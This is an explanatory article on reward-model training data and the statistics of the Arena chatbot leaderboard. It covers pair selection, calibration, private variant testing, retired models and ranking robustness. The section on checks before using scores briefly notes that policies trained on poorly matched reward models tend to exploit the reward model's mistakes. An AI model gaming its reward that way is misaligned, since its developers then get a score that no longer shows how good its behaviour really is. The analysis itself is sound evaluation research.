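Accuracy was poor at both extremes, where connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is expected because connectivity is a worst-case measure. Connectivity was highest in the table at −0.5, where winners lean towards high scores exactly as strongly as losers lean towards low ones.

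The names "easy" and "hard" can be misleading. At α = −16, the winners also have low scores, because their distribution has to follow the losers'. Each extreme therefore concentrates the comparisons on a few responses at one end of the scale. The experiment is good evidence against narrow coverage, but it does not show that pairs with large score gaps are bad.

In another test, they kept the order of the responses but spaced their scores evenly, which enlarged the smallest gaps. The reward model then reached a given accuracy with much less data. The benefit was largest for the closest 10% and 30% of pairs, and it shrank as the number of labels grew.

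#### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They kept the embeddings from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fixed and trained only a linear function that turns them into a score. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, using new labels from a stronger reward model.

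| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety and have low connectivity to the test pairs. SHP has the smallest margins but the best connectivity, and comes second. UltraFeedback has the largest margins and fairly good connectivity, and comes first.

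The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets can't establish it. UltraFeedback also had the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data, and HH-RLHF did slightly worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having nearly four times the connectivity. The connectivity measure itself may be unreliable. Training and test pairs from the same distribution should have a connectivity of 1, yet UltraFeedback's is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. The measure takes a worst case over a large embedding, which is probably very sensitive to chance when the samples are small. A safer conclusion is that reward models should be trained on comparisons that resemble the ones they will have to make.

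### Choosing which responses to compare

For a fixed list of items, the most informative comparison is an even match, but for a reward model, information also depends on how much the two responses differ. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that the information from a pair is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference between the two scores' gradients, where p is the probability that the first response is preferred and a gradient describes how a score changes with the network's weights. Two near-copies are an even match, but comparing them provides almost no information because their gradients are nearly the same.

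With one feature, the best pair for learning a shared weight is quite lopsided. Suppose each unit of some quality adds 1 logit to a response's score, and the network has to learn that weight. A pair that differs by d units carries d² × p(1 − p) of information about the weight, where p is the probability that the better response wins. At half a unit, p is 62% and the information is 0.06. The information peaks at 0.44 at 2.4 units, where p is 92%, and falls to 0.17 at 5 units because the outcome is nearly certain.

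#### PILAF

PILAF samples pairs of responses while the policy is still training. It is mainly used with DPO, which treats β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) as the reward and so needs no separate reward model. Half the time, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy, as usual. The other half, it draws one response from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference policy π_ref and the other from a version pulled back towards it.

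In the exact form of the method, these proportions change how often a pair appears, relative to ordinary sampling, by a factor proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win probability that the current policy implies. This factor is about three times as large for a pair at 91% as for an even pair. DPO learns from errors in win probability, but the goal is to correct errors in reward. The same error in reward changes the win probability less on a lopsided pair, so the method samples lopsided pairs more often to compensate.

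Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version of PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to supply the labels. When they collected labels in large rounds, PILAF matched the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training and labelling. It finished with an average reward of −9.80, against −10.16 for ordinary sampling, and stayed closer to the reference model (a KL of 25 against 35). When they collected new labels at every step, the rewards were nearly equal, at −4.88 and −4.96, but PILAF again had the lower KL, at 15 against 22. Generating the responses takes 50% more computation than ordinary sampling, which is worthwhile if people provide the labels. The saving could be smaller with human judges, because the simulated labels were generated from the Bradley–Terry model and the same reward model did the final evaluation.

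#### Uncertain order or large gaps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, take almost the opposite approach. They want the reward model to order every pair in a given pool correctly, so they label pairs whose order is still in doubt. If one pair has an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5, a label would be wasted on the first, whose order is already clear, but useful on the second. Standard designs select pairs by interval width alone, so they would choose the first.

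Their design therefore minimises the largest ratio of uncertainty to gap over all pairs. They prove that it needs close to the smallest possible number of labels, up to a constant, if the score is a linear function of known features and no pair is exactly tied. They also report better sample efficiency than existing methods on real and synthetic data. Because the design aims only to rank outputs correctly, it suits best-of-n sampling better than training with a KL penalty.

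*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs. For each prompt, 30 language models each wrote a response, a selection method chose two of the 30 responses, and an AI judge labelled them. The researchers trained two models on each dataset, one with DPO and one as a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. Differences below 0.008 in the DPO column or 0.02 in the reward-model column could be due to chance.

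| How the method chooses the two responses | DPO, mean of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best responses (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Actual best and worst, after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | +0.111 | +0.318 |
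| Always a large and a small Qwen model, no judge (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Large gaps helped both reward models and DPO, but they helped DPO much more. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better DPO results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models improved more gradually. Random pairs worked well for them, which may be because 30 models of very different sizes produce plenty of variety without any selection.

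DeltaQwen was the best method for DPO and by far the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model results to its lack of diversity. The formula ln(p⁺/p⁻) suggests a mechanism, since a reward model trained on these pairs learns what distinguishes a large Qwen model from a small one, and most pairs in a benchmark differ in other ways.

These results don't refute Zhao and Jun, who start from a fixed pool with two responses per prompt, so they cannot create large quality gaps by pairing strong models with weak ones. The labels also matter, because the AI judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* rated each response separately from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average was labeled the winner. The label on a close pair could therefore depend on a single point in one rating.

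Sun and colleagues also found evidence for using pairs with large gaps in score. They scored ten responses to each prompt and compared either the two middle-ranked responses or the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to select better responses at all. Randomly chosen pairs from a single language model had gaps almost as small as the middle pairs. Comparing responses to different prompts helped a lot when the gaps were small but made little difference when they were large, so greater variety probably explains much of the benefit of cross-prompt labels.

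### Checks before using the scores

A reward model should be tested on held-out pairs of responses written by the policy it will train or select from. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback.

| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
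|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Choosing by accuracy on the public dataset would select the reward model that is worst on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that models like this one gave poor results in training and tended to let the policy exploit their mistakes. The held-out prompts should be absent from the training data, and the check should be repeated as the policy changes. The same sample of responses can also be used to calculate the reward variance, without further labelling.

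A reward model can fail on close pairs even when its overall accuracy is high, and the final choice in best-of-n sampling is between close candidates. To check for this, an analyst can measure accuracy on only the pairs whose predicted score gap is below 0.5, where the predicted win probability is between 50% and 62%. Even a perfect reward model would be right only about 56% of the time on these pairs, because the judges are divided. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the model cannot order them. Telling 56% from 50% takes about 1,000 labelled pairs, so a general test set may contain too few close pairs. The check is most important for datasets built from pairs with large gaps, since they contain few close ones.

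Anyone who trains with a KL penalty should also check calibration, which is how closely the predicted win probabilities match the observed win rates. The analyst groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and counts how often the favourite wins. If favourites predicted to win 90% of the time win only 80%, their true gap is 1.39 logits rather than 2.20. If all the gaps are too large by the same factor, multiplying every score by 0.63 corrects them, and raising β by 58% has the same effect on training. Repeating the count for each type of prompt shows whether the gaps are too large for programming, say, and too small for writing. The test pairs should be ordinary samples from the policy, because pairs selected for their large gaps provide little evidence about calibration near 50%.

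## Building and auditing a public leaderboard

Unlike the developer of a reward model, readers of a public leaderboard usually can't test the scores on fresh pairs. They have to rely on how the organisers choose pairs, filter votes and fit the scores. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has changed all three several times since 2024.

### From vote to score

Arena's visitors can vote for either answer, declare a tie or choose "both are bad". Arena excludes some of these votes before fitting the scores, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the main filters. Since July 2025, Arena has capped the number of votes on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users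 whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

The rules for choosing pairs and weighting votes have changed more. In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues gave more comparisons to models of similar strength. They also described a rule under which the chance of choosing a pair is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and v is the estimated variance of its results. The expression measures how much one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. Their fit then reweights the votes to undo the effect of this uneven sampling.

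Arena probably did not follow both rules in practice. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that Arena used the sampling rule. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the calculation from a public Arena notebook, and that calculation gives no extra weight to rare pairs.

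In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved scheme that weights battles (its word for comparisons) in inverse proportion to how often they appear. It warned that confidence intervals would widen and more models would tie, as usually happens when rare pairs count more heavily.

The sampling policy changed too. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), last updated that September, a public model's chance of selection rose with its score and with the uncertainty of that score. Arena's policy (2026), updated on 30 April, makes the chances "typically uniform", with exceptions such as extra battles for new or leading models. Uniform sampling doesn't correct the imbalance in votes that Arena collected under earlier policies, so fitting the scores still requires the weights.

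### Votes from direct chats

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user normally talks to a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May. Arena found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards, much as OSCAR does for the position bias of AI judges.

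The same-company effect may not be purely a bias, since someone already chatting with one company's model may like how that company's models write. Removing the effect is a choice about what the score should mean, and it makes sense if the score should describe preferences in a fresh conversation. Using a single term for the effect also assumes that the advantage is equally large for every company.

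The two terms also don't correct for a difference in ties. Ordinary battles include ties, but Arena discards direct-chat battles that the user skips, so every remaining direct-chat vote has a winner. Suppose 30% of ordinary battles between A and B are ties, and A wins 70% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, A has a 64% win rate and a 100-point lead, but without ties it has a 70% win rate and a 147-point lead. As direct-chat votes make up more of the data, gaps between scores could widen even though no model has improved. Direct-chat prompts are also longer, harder and more often about coding than the others, so adding them changes which tasks the scores describe.

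### What "unbiased" covers

Arena states that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". This is true if the target is the set of scores that fit best when every pair counts equally, for a fixed list of models and a fixed population of users and prompts, because reweighting cancels the pair frequencies from the fit, as shown in an earlier section.

Even these scores are only approximately unbiased, because they are not a simple average of the votes. With 100 votes on a pair whose true win rate is 76%, the estimated score gap is about 2.5 points too large on average. This error is negligible with thousands of votes.

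More seriously, reweighting works only if every pair of models has some chance of meeting. Under Arena's policy, at least one model in every battle is publicly available, so two unreleased models never meet. A developer who uses private results to choose between two variants is therefore comparing them only by how they did against public models. In the earlier three-system example, if A and B are unreleased and C is the only public model, the fit puts B 311 points ahead of A, although 55% of judges prefer A. An error that large is unlikely on Arena, which has many public models, but more votes would not remove whatever error there is.

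Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% can involve an unreleased one. Arena includes battles against unlisted models, such as retired ones, when it fits the scores, but it does not specify whether battles against unreleased models are included. If they are, the published scores depend partly on opponents that readers can't see.

### The dispute over private testing

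*The Leaderboard Illusion* accuses Arena of favouring a few large companies. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles with a script that prompted each model to identify itself. From the answers, they identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta before it launched its Llama 4 models, and 16 more on the vision leaderboard. They also found ten from Google and none from academic labs. These attributions are approximate because models sometimes give the wrong identity, as when some of Arena's own experimental systems answered "ChatGPT".

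Singh and colleagues object that a company could test many variants, publish the best score and keep the rest secret, under a policy they describe as unstated and available only to preferred providers. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it has published its rules on unreleased models since March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere test nine. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can be open to everyone and still mainly benefit companies that know about it and have dozens of variants to test.

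#### Lucky variants and better variants

The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points from testing 10. LMArena estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to shrink to zero as new votes arrive.

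Most of the disagreement arises because the two simulations measure different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that sets out Arena's objections, simulates identical variants, so the best score is due only to luck. Singh and colleagues simulate some variants that are better than others, so the best score reflects both luck and quality.

The two parts can be calculated separately. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of 6.3 points. The table shows how far the best observed score lies above the average variant's, assuming that true scores and errors are both normally distributed.

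| Variants tested | Standard deviation of true scores | Expected lead of the best score | Part due to luck | Part due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 39.2 | 3.6 | 35.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 47.2 | 4.3 | 42.9 |

Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for 50 identical variants and about 56 points for 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20. Their figures are higher than the table's because they use an approximation that overstates the maximum of a small group. The table's figure for identical variants is fairly close to Arena's.

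LMArena is therefore right that the luck is small, and new votes reduce it further. Adding 3,000 new votes to the original 3,000 halves the expected luck, and using only the new votes removes it. The real differences remain however many votes arrive, and they are large by the standards of the leaderboard. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in 58% of comparisons, a gap of only 56 points.

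How much variants really differ is uncertain. Gaining 50 points from picking the best of 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 26 points. The only real evidence comes from two variants of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, a gap of 38 points. With that standard deviation, two variants would typically differ by 30 to 40 points, so the figure is plausible, but a single pair can't establish it.

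LMArena considers it good if testing helps companies find their best model. This is true to the extent that a higher Arena score means a better model for people elsewhere. If half of the true variation between variants came from features that appeal specifically to Arena's voters, about half of the 43 points in the table's last row would not carry over to other users. Even if the whole gain is real, it can mislead someone comparing two companies' typical models when one company tested 50 variants and the other tested one.

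Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, which makes the gap 1.1 times its standard error. Two identical models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that small differences in rank can be meaningless, but not that Arena's scores are less accurate than its intervals imply.

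#### Does the Bradley–Terry model require unbiased sampling?

The Bradley–Terry model specifies the probability of each result for a given pair, and assumes nothing about which pairs are compared. If the model is correct, comparing some pairs more often than others affects only the precision of the scores. Singh and colleagues argue instead that the model assumes comparisons come from an "unbiased sampling process", and that picking the best variant violates this assumption.

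When someone scores several variants and picks the best after seeing the results, its score is too high on average, even if every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that the maximum of several noisy estimates has a higher expected value than a single one. Its proof is correct but applies equally to other noisy measurements, such as exam marks or lap times. The remedy is to collect new votes after the choice, and a different statistical model would not help.

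Biased sampling within a pair, however, would make the win rate itself wrong, and the fit would reproduce the error. This would happen if Arena kept A's wins over B but lost some of its defeats, or if A met B only on prompts that suit A.

#### Unequal sampling and access to data

Singh and colleagues recorded single models from OpenAI and Google each taking part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a small company. If Arena had sampled 50 models equally, each would have taken part in 4%. The daily samples are small. OpenAI's figure is 34 battles out of 100, with a margin of error from about 25% to 44%, and Reka's is 5 out of 151. These are also the highest values over many days and models, so a company with more models had more chances to record a high one. The difference is too large to be chance, but the ten-to-one ratio is imprecise.

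LMArena confirms that it shows the best models more often, which it says makes the site more enjoyable to use. Before July 2025, the fit apparently gave rarely compared pairs no extra weight, so this practice could have shifted the scores wherever the Bradley–Terry model fitted badly. Reweighting now deals with that problem for pairs of models that are compared with each other.

Model developers have unequal access to Arena's data. A company that serves its own model through an API sees the prompts that Arena's users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all data, OpenAI 20.4%, open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) 29.7%, and fully open-source models 8.9%. LMArena, which put the share for all open models at 40.9%, objected that an earlier version of the paper left out open-weight models. The paper's revised figures for the two open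 groups add up to 38.6%, so this part of the dispute is largely settled.

To test how useful the data are, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, using an AI judge.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
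| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase in win rate corresponds to about 204 Elo points, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena replies that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but some gain on the live site is still plausible because its prompts repeat. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

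#### What changed afterwards

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every variant and limiting how many a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has not adopted either proposal. Its April 2026 policy still lets a developer test several variants, subject to capacity, and withdraw an unreleased one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it completes the tests and publishes the score.

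Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score as preliminary if it first tested the model anonymously. The mark stays until enough votes arrive after the public release. This addresses the problem of lucky test results, provided that the final score doesn't rely heavily on votes from the anonymous test. Hays and colleagues note that developers gain nothing from such luck if the public ranking uses only fresh data. If a model appears on the leaderboard shortly before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical.

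LMArena has published its scoring code and example datasets, so outsiders can repeat the method on the released votes. But LMArena releases only some of its data, and Singh and colleagues concluded that it removes private battles before release. A full audit would need a record of every battle, including the date, the position of each model, the probability of choosing that pair, and whether a filter removed the vote. Unreleased models could appear in the record under permanent aliases.

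### Retired models and changing prompts

A model's score can become misleading after it leaves the site. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between early March and late April 2025, and they call these models silently deprecated. By their count, Arena had retired 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired, and at least nine of these must also be among the 205, since the two counts total 252. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

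Retiring models does harm mainly because the prompts change over time. Without such changes, old votes would still link the retired models to the others. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% by January 2025. A model retired in 2023 therefore has a score based mostly on English prompts, while its successors are scored on a much more multilingual set.

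A simulation by Singh and colleagues shows how retiring a model can distort the ranking when the mix of tasks changes. Four models, A to D, compete on two kinds of task. Most battles in the first half use the first task, and most in the second half use the second. B beats D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. If the switch between tasks were complete and D stayed throughout, B would win 55% of their battles and lead D by 35 points. If D retired halfway, B would win 90% and lead by 382 points. In the simulation, D's early retirement also changed the ranks of the other three models, because their scores depend partly on their old results against D.

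The win rates in this example are extreme, since few models go from losing nine times out of ten to winning four times out of five. The ranking without retirement is also not the only correct one, although Singh and colleagues treat it that way, because it gives the old and new tasks equal weight and someone choosing a system today cares mainly about the new ones. Still, the mechanism is real, and weighting by pair frequency doesn't correct it, because every vote between B and D comes from the earlier period. Giving those votes more weight increases the influence of outdated prompts.

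Judges can change as well. Users on Arena judge many fixed model versions over many months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses these versions to separate changes in the judges from changes in the models, and reports that the judges' standards are rising. Stricter judges don't necessarily change which answer wins, but they may choose "both are bad" more often. If a fifth of votes changed from picking a winner to "both are bad", and these were counted as ties in the fit, a lead of 200 points would shrink to 154.

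Organisers can limit these problems by continuing to show a few retired models at a low rate, at least those whose weights are public. They can also fit scores only to recent votes and publish older models on a separate, dated list.

### How two votes changed first place

Huang and colleagues found that removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, which had been second. In both removed votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

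Testing every possible combination of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models. It then removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm that the order changes. It can miss small sets of votes that would change the order, but the sets it reports are certain to do so.

Surprising results have the most influence on a model's score. As a rough example, suppose a model has 5,000 votes with an average of 0.2 units of information each, or 1,000 units in total. Removing a loss that had only a 5% chance of happening raises the model's score by about 0.95/1,000 logits, or 0.17 points. Removing two such losses raises it by about a third of a point, while the standard error of the score is 5.5 points. The top two models must have been almost exactly level, so their order was very weak evidence of which was better.

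The test is designed to find the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The unusual votes are not necessarily mistakes, because a strong model should sometimes lose to a weak one. Deleting those losses would exaggerate the strong model's lead.

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other datasets.

| Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
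|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

They suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed prompts. That may be part of the reason, but its six models are also less likely to be nearly tied than the dozens on Chatbot Arena. Dataset size matters too, because reversing a gap of a given number of standard errors takes a larger percentage of the votes in a small dataset. In the illustration above, moving the score by one standard error takes about 33 of the most surprising votes. With four times as many votes, it would take about 66, which is half the percentage, even though the larger dataset is more reliable. A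 gap's size relative to its standard error is therefore a better guide to its reliability than the share of votes needed to reverse it.

### Entering the same model more than once

Developers can also benefit from luck without private testing, by publicly entering several near-copies of one model. Each copy gives the developer another try at a lucky high score, but it also adds a competitor, which slightly changes every other model's score. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, the benefit of the extra try outweighs the effect of the added competitor for any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on some leaderboard the developer cares about.

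For example, if ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

Hays and colleagues also simulated the effect on Arena, using the scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones. With a single copy, some models rose by seven or more places. First and twentieth place were only 56 points apart, or about 3 points per place, so a small random error in a score can move a model several places. The gains were largest on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as those for coding and expert prompts.

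Under the proposed rule, You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer ranks its own models. The organisers fit the scores as usual, then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first above the second. If the first scores 1440 and the second 1452, the second drops to 1440, and if the scores are reversed, nothing changes. Either way, the developer's best score is the first copy's, so the second copy brings no advantage. The organisers don't need to know which models are copies.

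If developers rank their models correctly, the rule never increases the largest error in the scores. But if a developer mistakenly ranks a model whose true score is 1480 below a 1440 model, its score will stay at 1440 however many votes it gets. One variant of the rule avoids this by ignoring the developer's ranking when the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap. Developers may also have a reason to misreport their rankings. If a company's best model is closed but its second-best could win the leaderboard for open models, the company may rank the open one first so that an unlucky score for the closed one can't lower it. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive.

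The rule covers only copies that a developer enters under its own name. It also doesn't prevent a developer from releasing a weak model for its main model to beat.

### A checklist for reading a score gap

Suppose Arena lists system P at 1462 and system Q at 1450, each with a 95% confidence interval of 6 points either way.

1. Check that both scores come from the same leaderboard, category and date. Arena also calculates style-controlled scores, which adjust for how answers are written, and these don't belong in a comparison with unadjusted ones.

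2. Convert the gap into a win rate. Twelve points means that P should win about 52% of comparisons with Q, with ties counted as half. On a crowded leaderboard, that small advantage can span four places.

3. Compare the gap with its own margin of error. If the two errors are roughly independent, the margin is √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points, so a gap of 12 is probably not chance. A gap of 10 would also pass, even though the two intervals overlap. Arena reports a "rank spread" for each model, which assumes the best case for that model and the worst case for all the others, and then the reverse. Models with overlapping spreads count as tied, which is a stricter standard.

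4. Look for a preliminary tag, and find out how many variants the developer tested. If P was the luckiest of 20 near-identical variants and all its votes came from those tests, luck would account for about 6 of the 12 points.

5. Look up the direct results between P and Q if they are available. With 400 votes, the win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is too large to confirm a 52% win rate. But if Q won 60% of those votes, the overall scores would be a poor guide to this pair.

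6. Check when each system collected its votes. If Q retired a year before P arrived, they never met and probably faced different prompts. Systems that were active alongside both can provide a link, but only if their own results stayed stable over that year.

7. Find the category closest to the intended use and repeat steps 2 and 3 there. The intervals will be wider because there are fewer votes, and P's lead may disappear or reverse.
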